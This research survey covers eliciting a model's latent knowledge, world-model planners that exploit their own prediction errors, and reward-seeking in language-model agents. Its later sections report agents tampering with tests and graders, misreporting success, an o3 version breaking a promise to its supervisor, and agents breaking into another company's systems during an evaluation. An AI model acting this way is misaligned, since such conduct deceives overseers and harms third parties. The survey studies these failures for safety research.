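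The ACE method deals with labels that fit two concepts equally well. For example, if every waterbird in a set of photographs is on water and every land bird is on land, a classifier could learn either the bird or the background. ACE trains two classifiers to fit these labelled photographs. It also shows them unlabelled photographs, including some of waterbirds on land. It finds the ones on which the classifiers disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there. Ideally, one classifier ends up classifying birds and the other backgrounds. Someone then has to choose between them, which may require labelling a few of the unlabelled photographs.

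When the classifiers disagree about the vault, choosing between them is easy. The one that predicts "no diamond" should be right, because the measurements are wrong only when they look too good. ACE came within 0.01 of the best method on the vault. On the stories, it clearly beat the baselines but not the best method. ACE used none of the untrusted measurements, so it might still work on a planner that never leaves traces of failed tampering.

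However, the result depends on a fortunate setting. Daniels and colleagues set ACE's minimum expected rate of disagreement on the untrusted examples to 10%, which was roughly the true share of fakes. In their other experiments, ACE did badly when the expected rate was higher than the real one. They suggest a way to estimate the real rate from unlabelled data, but describe their rule as somewhat ad hoc. The classifiers may also come to disagree about something irrelevant.

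### Searching for truth without labels

Some researchers have tried to find what a model takes to be true without any labels at all. The best-known attempt is contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022. They turned each question into two statements, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. A probe then assigns each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training minimises

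(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if one of them is close to zero, which keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. The probe was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

Many features besides truth have these properties. For any yes-or-no feature *f* of a question, such as whether it mentions a politician, a probe with p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f makes both terms zero, whatever the right answers are. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised this objection in 2023 and showed that the problem occurs in practice. When they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews, the probe often learned which word was there instead of whether the review was positive. An unsupervised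 probe may therefore find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

Labels from easy cases can help train a probe to find the correct answer when a model's output is wrong. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained "quirky" models to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name was "Alice". They then trained probes on the Alice prompts and tested whether these could recover the correct answers on the Bob prompts. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in score between the two contexts, and 75% when the Bob questions were also harder than those in its training data. The models must have kept the information needed for the correct answers, because they still had to produce those answers on the Alice prompts. A model that always gave Bob's answers might not keep that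 information.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether both kinds of method could handle more realistic data. The experiments used prompts and probes on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the language model Llama 3.1. Many of the methods do well on school mathematics problems if half the proposed solutions are right and no other feature of the data stands out.

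The results got worse when the researchers added prominent features unrelated to whether a solution was right, such as flattery, punctuation or verb tense. Most methods detected political leaning better than truth in statements by politicians, even though the prompt clearly asked about truth. On online comments that could be classified in two ways, most methods detected toxicity when the prompt asked for the other classification.

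In one test, the model had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The unsupervised methods did poorly even when half the training sequences were safe, partly because they responded to the length of the sequences, and they often did worse when 99% or 100% were safe. This matters because an owner looking for tampering would expect to have very few examples of it.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed political opinions in with the mathematics. A method should be unsure about such opinions, but many were at least as confident about them as about the mathematics. One method, which repeatedly gave the model its own earlier answers as examples, ended up marking every liberal opinion as correct.

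The researchers hoped to get better results by combining several probes, or by training one probe on both easy labels and consistency. Combining probes stopped political leaning from affecting the results on the politicians' statements, but didn't stop toxicity from affecting the results on the comments. No method was reliable on all three challenges. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) adds that even a method that passed these tests could fail silently in real use, where there would be no true labels to check it against.

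### Getting a model to reveal a secret

Other experiments start with a model that uses some piece of knowledge but won't state it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to keep a secret:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
- Another follows an instruction written in a simple code, such as to reply in Polish, but won't reveal what the instruction is.
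- A third gives advice suited to a man or a woman while denying that it knows the user's gender.

A smaller model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret using various tools. The most effective was to write the start of the secret-keeper's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the secret-keeper continue. With this method, or by getting the secret-keeper to write the user's next message, the auditor guessed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Both methods worked less well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word. Asking for it in another language helped.

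Tools that read the activations also helped, but less. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into the words they would make most likely if processing stopped there. The sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. Both can fail if the model refuses to answer and doesn't retrieve the secret, because the activations may then contain nothing about it to read.

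An earlier draft reported much better results from these tools. Cywiński and colleagues found that training two of the models on little besides the secret had left traces of it throughout their activations. When they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, the advantage disappeared. Other tests on specially trained models may be too easy for the same reason.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using models that their developers had already trained to hide information. Chinese language models often refuse to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, or give false answers. They sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have some of the information. The researchers selected 90 questions that one such model, Qwen3-32B,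 tended to answer badly, and used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 facts for checking the answers.

Three methods most reliably made two Qwen3 models more truthful: dropping the usual chat formatting and having the model continue a plain document, showing it 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions, and training it on general examples of honesty. The document that worked best for Qwen3-32B gave a censored AI's answer, then introduced an "Unbiased AI" whose answer the model had to complete. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none got rid of every false answer.

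Detecting the falsehoods was easier. When asked whether its own answer was false, a censored model did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less computation.

This result helps show what a model has learned from human writing, but it is less helpful for the vault. A model can write as an "Unbiased AI" because many people have written accurately about Tiananmen Square. If a screen fools everyone who looks at the vault, the model has no informed person's account to imitate, and the method may produce only what a sincere but mistaken person would say.

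Models can also fail to report what they know even when no one has trained them to hide it. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model gives a wrong answer or says it is unsure, the right answer is often among the other words it gave a high probability. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) likewise concludes that the leading models have stored nearly all the facts in its tests but can't recall many of them. A wrong answer about the diamond might therefore be a failure of recall, which penalising dishonesty wouldn't fix. Even if the right answer is among those the model considers likely, the owner still needs a way to tell which one it is.

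### A detector that a planner can search against

In all these experiments, the researchers could check the answers, and some used them to choose or adjust their methods. Roger and colleagues used the true outcomes of untrusted examples to decide which techniques to feature, and Casademunt and colleagues adjusted their methods using ten questions whose answers they knew. An owner who can't tell which vaults are empty couldn't choose or adjust methods this way.

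The experiments also used human concepts. A programmer defined "diamond" as a type of object in the Python vault, so it was clear what the detector should find. A planner that described the vault in its own concepts might have no variable that matched "diamond", and these scores don't measure how well a probe would work on such a planner.

Redwood's datasets were also fixed in advance, so no AI was trying to get past the detector. Roger and colleagues recommend training an AI that has a reason to tamper and testing detectors on it. Suppose a detector misses 3.8% of fakes, as the best one did on the vault, and a planner can choose from 100 ways of tampering. If the detector's mistakes were independent, its chance of catching all 100 would be 0.962¹⁰⁰, or about 2%. Real tampering plans resemble one another, which would improve the detector's chances, but a powerful planner could also consider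 far more than 100.

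## Experiments with planners that score predicted latent states

Researchers outside Redwood have built robots and game-playing agents that choose actions by scoring the latent states they predict. Redwood's tests did not include a planner that was trying to get past the detectors.

### A robot arm with a picture for a goal

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a planner from Meta that controls a robot arm. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the latents of hidden patches. Meta then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The predictor forecasts the next frame's latent from the current latent, the arm's position and a proposed movement. The training used no labels for tasks, rewards or success.

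To set a goal, a user supplies a photograph of the finished task, which the encoder turns into a latent z_g. The planner then looks for the movements a₁ to a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁.

Here *z* is the latent of the current camera image, *s* is the arm's position, and *P* is the predicted latent after the last movement. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two latents, which each contain about 360,000 numbers. The search method, the cross-entropy method, samples hundreds of random plans, keeps the best, samples new ones near those, and repeats.

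Assran and colleagues tested the planner in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a system that imitates recorded demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
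| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

For the last two tasks, V-JEPA 2-AC also received pictures of two intermediate stages.

The planner's goal may not refer to real cups, even though the planner moves them. The encoder processes each frame separately, so a photograph of the finished task held in front of the lens would score about as well as the finished task itself. None of the tasks gave the arm a way to do this. Training doesn't determine what the goal refers to either, because in every deployed system of this type, according to *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), the designers wrote the distance function by hand after training the model.

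Holding up the photograph would be a failure caused by a wrong referent. A planner can also fail because its prediction is wrong. We can usually tell these failures apart by encoding a picture of the real result.

| | Predicted latent matches the goal | Latent of the real picture matches the goal | Task is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong prediction | Yes | No | No |
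| Wrong referent | Yes | Yes | No |

The weaknesses that Assran and colleagues report are mostly wrong predictions. For instance, if the base of the robot is out of view, the model can't reliably predict which direction a command will move the arm, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. In one test, the planner gave its best score to a movement of about 5 cm when the right one was 10 cm. The planner can correct such errors by taking a new picture and replanning after each movement.

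### Larger models and harder tasks

Meta has since improved both the encoder and the predictor. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 20 percentage points in grasping from a better encoder. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (*RoboJEPA*, 2026) kept that encoder and the same kind of goal, but trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 types of robot. Given only a picture of the final state, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it in 27%. A photograph would have to fool two cameras, because the model also used one on the robot's wrist.

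In one simulated task, the robot has to push an object to a target and return to its starting pose, so the goal picture differs from the first picture only in where the object is. No model trained with fewer than about 10²² arithmetic operations succeeded, although much smaller models could steer the arm. The smaller models had the same goal picture, so they presumably failed because they could not accurately predict what pushing does. The larger models' success is evidence that their predictions include the object's movement, but a picture of the object in the right place would still meet the goal.

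Scoring by distance to a picture can also leave a planner stuck. In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026), a robot faced a drawer blocked by a cup. V-JEPA 2-AC, after further training on the researchers' robot, succeeded in 3 of 20 trials. An extended planner that had learned from its own attempts moved the cup aside first and succeeded in 12. Across six tasks, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 24 of 120 trials and the extended planner in 64. Getting stuck like this is probably a failure to find a good plan, which is different from finding a plan that meets the goal only in the model.

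### Diamonds in Minecraft

Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 doesn't search for a plan before each action. It practises inside its world model and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it play the game itself during training. (An earlier Dreamer had learned to collect diamonds by playing, as *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports.)

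The world model first learned to predict the latents of future video frames from mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers then added a reward head, a small network that estimates the reward from the model's internal state, and a policy that copied human players. Finally, the world model generated the results of the policy's actions, the reward head scored them, and training made the policy more likely to take actions that scored better than expected.

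Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour games, each in a new random world. It made an iron pickaxe, which it needs to mine diamonds, in 29% of them and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. Before the last stage of training, it had made the pickaxe in 17% of games and never obtained a diamond. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get a diamond. The agent's results show that optimising a score computed from imagined latents can lead to real results, at least within a game, although the success rate was low.

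The "diamond" label comes from the game's software. The recordings include an event log, which Hafner and colleagues used to mark when a player had completed the task "mine_diamond". According to *MineDreamer* (2024), the simulator records the type of block whenever a player breaks one. *GROOT* (2023) adds that the log also covers picking up and crafting items. No human rater had to decide whether the screen showed a diamond, so the mistaken labels in Yudkowsky's strawberry argument don't arise. The diamond maximizer's question of what diamonds consist of doesn't arise either, because the game's code defines what a diamond is.

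Even this label might not match the goal exactly. In Minecraft, a player who breaks diamond ore with a stone pickaxe gets no diamond, so a reward for breaking the block would sometimes be given when the player had obtained nothing. While the policy is practising, the reward head also has no access to the log and computes reward from the predicted latents. If someone added a worthless block that looked exactly like diamond ore, the head would probably reward mining it, and the reward would then have the wrong referent. The test games contained no such block.

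Hafner and colleagues took precautions against wrong predictions. The part of the network that predicts the future does not receive the agent's task as input. Otherwise it might learn that players who are looking for diamonds tend to find them, and predict diamonds whatever the agent did. They also trained this part only on a random sample of play. Half the data for the policy and the reward head came from stretches in which a player completed a task, and a predictor trained on those would predict success too often.

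Robotics researchers now use similar reward heads. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a small classifier predicts whether an imagined latent state satisfies the task. The researchers trained it on demonstrations, using the states after each task was complete as positive examples. They decided against training a reward model for another world model, A2World, because its predictions weren't accurate enough to optimise a policy against.

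### Whether the latents contain objects at all

A goal about a diamond needs a variable that tracks diamonds, and a model can predict well without one. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained probes that could read the contents of each square of an Othello board from the activations of Othello-GPT, a network that had learned from lists of moves alone. This was some early evidence that networks do learn variables that track objects.

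A probe alone is weak evidence. Like the complicated maps that Sutter and colleagues studied, a flexible enough probe could itself compute the board from activations that store only the moves. Even a simple probe may detect information that the network doesn't use. Similarly, the clock in a power station can be used to predict when demand will peak, but moving its hands won't change demand.

Editing the board inside the network is a stronger test than probing, because it can show whether the network uses its record of the board to predict moves. When Li and colleagues did this, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board, even when no real game could have led to it.

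Linear probes of a network trained on Othello did poorly at first, when researchers trained them to tell black discs from white. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got them to work by looking instead for "mine" and "yours", because the network accurately represented whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than its colour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game and matched their internal states to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples.

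Even an intervention can't tell a "diamond" variable from a "diamond-like object" variable if the model makes the same forecasts for both.

Other networks seem to lack the variable that a person would expect. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very accurately. They wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation,

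F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where *F* is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Their method, the inductive bias probe, gives a model a small amount of new data and examines how it extrapolates. A model that already relied on Newtonian forces should learn to predict them easily. This one didn't, and when the researchers searched for the formula that best described its force predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

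This need not be surprising, since Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them with a force. But it means that good predictions are poor evidence that a model contains a particular variable. A designer who wanted to give this model a goal about gravitational force might find no variable in it that represents the force. That fault is different from a wrong prediction or a variable that refers to the wrong thing. However, the test is indirect, because it measures what the model learns easily and doesn't look for a representation of the force in its activations.

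Robot models have a similar weakness. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) finds that an encoder can leave out physical facts that a planner needs, and that planning succeeds more often when the encoder is also trained to predict physical quantities. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), a model whose latents are organised by object succeeded in 86.1% of robot planning trials, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Changing only the predictor to a better one raised V-JEPA 2.1's success rate to 58.3%, so the predictor explains much of the difference. The object structure and a changed goal score seem to account for the rest.

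### Plans that work only in the model

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that planners exploit their own models. It tests what happens when a planner searches for longer. In the main task, Wall, an agent in a simulator has to get through a door into another room. The planner uses a released world model called DINO-WM and scores plans by the distance between the predicted latent state and the latent of a goal picture. It refines its plan over 30 rounds, and the researchers carried out the plan from every round to see whether it worked.

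The plan succeeded on 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal fell throughout. Of the 122 problems that the planner had solved in at least one round, its final plan failed on 64. Tian and colleagues found the same pattern with other models, tasks and search methods. In 7 of 13 combinations, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them.

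A plan can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and the search keeps both kinds of plan. On Wall in round 10, 85% of the difference in predicted score between two plans carried over to their real results. By round 20 only 44% did, so the planner was selecting mostly for errors in the model.

Tian and colleagues showed that these predictions were wrong by encoding the simulator's actual image. Its distance from the goal had risen, while the predicted distance had fallen. They traced the error to the Wall training data, where the agent moved twice as far in the images as in the stored positions. The model therefore learned to underestimate how far each action would move the agent, and the planner found plans with overly large actions that exploited this error.

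It was hard to tell from the model's predictions which plans would fail. The predicted distance to the goal separated failing plans from successful ones with a score of 0.51 on Wall (0.5 is chance), and no other measure based on the prediction scored above 0.63. A failing plan typically ended in a predicted state that looked as realistic as any in the training data.

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies. The table gives the success rate of the final plan on Wall and on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube.

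| Remedy | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% | 61% |
| Stop the search early | 56% | 68% |
| Penalise plans on which five predictors disagree | 61% | Not reported |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% |
| Retrain on corrected positions | 82% | Not reported |

The round-trip check is their own method. A small extra network *g* looks at two consecutive predicted latents and estimates how much movement would take the agent from one to the other. The planner then adds a penalty proportional to

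r = average over *t* of ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − sₜ‖²,

where ẑₜ is the predicted latent at step *t* and sₜ is the total movement the plan calls for in that step. If a plan calls for a large movement but its predicted states imply a small one, the penalty is high. The check uses totals because each step covers five actions, and the states before and after don't reveal the five separately. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time. It isn't a general improvement, though, and one planner that had rarely lost a solution fell from 67% to 52%.

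Letting the agent replan from a new image is also very effective. When the Wall planner stopped each search after 10 rounds and made a second plan this way, it succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check still helped after replanning, raising success from 70% to 81%.

Policies that practise in a learned model can go wrong in the same way. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a policy trained inside a model of a battle game with ten heroes. Continued training quickly reduced the policy's real win rate to almost zero, while measurements inside the model showed steady progress. The policy was learning to stop fighting, which no measurement inside the model revealed. Retraining the world model on the policy's real games improved the real win rate by 9.2 percentage points.

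In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) likewise retrain a model on the trajectories its planner produces. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) trains agents to estimate how far they can trust an imagined state. In one maze, an agent that acted on this estimate reached the goal at step 190, compared with step 362 for the original agent.

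Sometimes the predictions are right but the scoring is wrong. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) describes an agent that imagined 15 steps ahead in tasks that lasted about 10. Its model was good at predicting when a task would end, but the score still included latents from after that point. The model had never trained on such latents, and they did not represent any state of the task. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a failure of reference, and the fix was to make the score account for the ending.

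Most of the other remedies depend on the prediction turning out wrong, which wouldn't happen if the arm held a photograph of the goal in front of its camera. The arm would make the planned movements, so the round-trip check would find nothing wrong. A new camera image would show the goal achieved, and retraining on the result would confirm that the plan works.

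## What trained language models pursue when the score and the task differ

Language models that work as agents can often make a task look finished without doing it. For example, a coding agent scored by a set of tests can change the tests instead of writing a program that works.

An agent's success on ordinary tasks can't show whether it is pursuing the task or the score. An agent that aims to write working programs will write the same code as one that aims for approval from its grader (whatever scores its work, such as a set of tests or another model), as long as the tests catch every faulty program. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a game-playing agent that its trainers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

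Cheating doesn't show what a model is pursuing either. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-hacking (getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend) from reward-seeking (working out what will be rewarded and then doing it).

| | Works out what will earn reward | Doesn't think about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the designers intended | Leaves the tests alone because a grader would notice | Simply solves the task |
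| Gets reward in an unintended way | Fakes a pass because it expects a higher score | A boat in a racing game spins in circles because that scored well in training |

An agent that behaves well only because it expects to be checked is the hardest to recognise. One way to detect it is to change its beliefs about what the grader approves of. Its behaviour should then change, whereas an agent that wants to do what the user asked should behave much as before. This test uses the same idea as comparing the vault planner's choices before and after the thieves leave town.

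### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The easiest way to change a model's beliefs is to put new information in its instructions, but models often distrust it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), one model took a stated conflict between grader and user for a test. Another sided with the user because it thought graders would reward that. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, so reading its written reasoning isn't enough to tell what it is pursuing.

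The researchers therefore changed the beliefs of the model under study through further training. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including news articles, textbooks and company memos, set in a world where OpenAI's grader gives higher marks to one style of Python code. It wrote a similar number in which another authority prefers the opposite style. One copy of the model under study trained on both sets, and a second copy trained on sets with the preferences swapped. None of the documents showed an AI following either preference, so the copies had no example to imitate.

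The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. For a style *f*, the measure is

grader gap = R(grader wants *f*, other doesn't) − R(other wants *f*, grader doesn't),

where R is the share of a copy's answers that use *f*. A model that always follows the grader scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores both authorities scores zero.

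The second authority is essential. In early trials the documents described only one, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that aims to please its users might follow the grader's taste on the assumption that users share it.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, the gap favoured the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the check failed for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that model's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

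### Four stages of one training run

The main experiment used four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and uneven on the other two.

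The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. Two copies of a model each promised their supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish their task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

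| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the coding styles, the researchers mostly compared odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, because percentages near 0 or 100 can't move much closer to those limits. By the same measure, the first belief roughly doubles the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplies the late version's odds by about 68. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a report to avoid bad consequences.

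Before the extra training, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Nearly all the change therefore came from the opposite belief, which would make sense if the model had already assumed that finishing was what counted. In one transcript, which the researchers picked because it was striking, the model recalled the leadership's rule, reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its promise, and then broke the promise.

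Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for a cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models seem to have learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

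This is the best evidence so far that training on a score can make a model's behaviour depend on the score itself, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The effect may not occur in every run, but Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just mean the method needs more adjusting.

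The experiment also has a small pointers problem. Documents about "the grader" change the intended belief only if the phrase matches the model's concept of what scores it. The researchers expect a match because representing the user, developer and grader is useful for any capable model, and much the same hope motivates natural latents. They concede that extensive reinforcement learning might give a model concepts that ordinary documents can't express.

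According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally represents environments that are easy to cheat in differently from those that aren't. Pushing the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. As with editing the board inside Othello-GPT, this suggests that the model uses the representation.

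### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A model can also pick up behaviour that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to track this. In its simplest form,

change in the average of *z* = Cov(w, z),

where *z* is how strongly an answer shows some trait, *w* is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to be high together. Suppose careful programmers tend to read the test file first, and careful programs score better. Training will then make reading the test file more common, even if the reward never depends on it.

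Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests that it makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a run has 10,000 practice tasks. If they all come from one environment, training has 10,000 chances to strengthen a trick that works only there. If they come from 100 environments, training has about 100 chances to strengthen each such trick, but still has 10,000 chances to strengthen "find out what the grader wants and do it".

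In *Physics of RL*, even a model that is initially very unlikely to reason about reward ends up doing so if its training is varied enough.

Training on varied tasks should weaken narrow tricks, but "do what the user asked" and "satisfy the grader" both work across environments. Variety favors the grader over the user only if the grader makes mistakes that the model can predict, because following the grader then earns a slightly higher score, as in Yudkowsky's strawberry argument. Designers who respond to a narrow trick by adding more kinds of task may therefore remove the trick without getting the goal they wanted.

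### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. These are some of Gray Swan's results:

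| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Google's models reward-hack at rates from 8.0% to 62.8%, so training a capable agent doesn't inevitably make it cheat often. But these rates don't show why a model does or doesn't cheat. A model might score 0.8% because it pursues the intended task, or because it predicts that a grader would detect cheating.

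Language models also cheat in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted.

Meinke discusses a more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation.

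### A goal, a habit or a misunderstanding

Meinke takes the July incident as a clear case of reward-seeking. Training had surely never rewarded breaking into that company, so the agents weren't repeating a previously rewarded action. They must have worked out that breaking in might help their scores.

This is persuasive against a narrow habit but less so against a broad one. According to Højmark and colleagues, some versions of o3 frequently looked for the grading program and read it. If that often helped during training, a model could acquire a general habit of finding out how it is scored. It could then follow that habit even where the score no longer matters, and a habit this flexible would be hard to distinguish from a goal.

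Experiments on groups of agents give the habit reading more support. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' work. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected. An agent pursuing only its score would have little reason to copy a rejected cheat. The habit also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen no one's work.

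Some cheating may be a misunderstanding. Faisal describes a case from the Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. The agent may have taken "free up space" literally rather than pursued a score. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often called it allowed.

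Misunderstood instructions probably don't explain all of the cheating. Kouremetis (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that the strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% on a set of security tasks, and the remaining 8.5% is hard to blame on unclear wording. Misunderstanding may not explain the cheating that stopped, either, because the strictest instructions also warned that cheating meant automatic failure, and a reward-seeking model would respond to that warning too.

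The o3 results are harder to explain as a misunderstanding, since the documents described both parties' wishes and the late version often followed the grader anyway. The results don't show why it pursued approval. It might pursue it for its own sake, or to avoid being changed by further training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several such motives are about as plausible as a desire for reward. The motives may not be very definite yet, and Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls the current behaviour "still somewhat incoherent". Teleosemantics doesn't settle the question, because what training selected for depends on whether we look at the weight changes or at the designers' purposes.

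### No objective to inspect

These language models have no separate objective like *u(z)*. The designers of Meta's robot planner know which latent its scoring function uses and can ask what that latent refers to. In a language model, the same training shapes the model's concepts and whatever aims it has, and nobody can look up which concept an aim takes as input.

A late version of o3 that breaks its promise may still have an accurate concept of honesty, just as the vault planner that puts up a screen correctly predicts that the diamond will probably be gone. The experiments therefore provide evidence about which quantity guides a model's choices, but little about whether its other concepts refer to the right things.

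These results bear most directly on systems that learn what to pursue from a score, including agents like Dreamer 4 that practise against a learned reward estimate. If a planner instead has a fixed objective over latents, training can change its predictions and its latents, but it can't replace the objective with a desire for approval. If that planner accepts a glass replica, it is probably because its "diamond" variable never distinguished glass from diamond.
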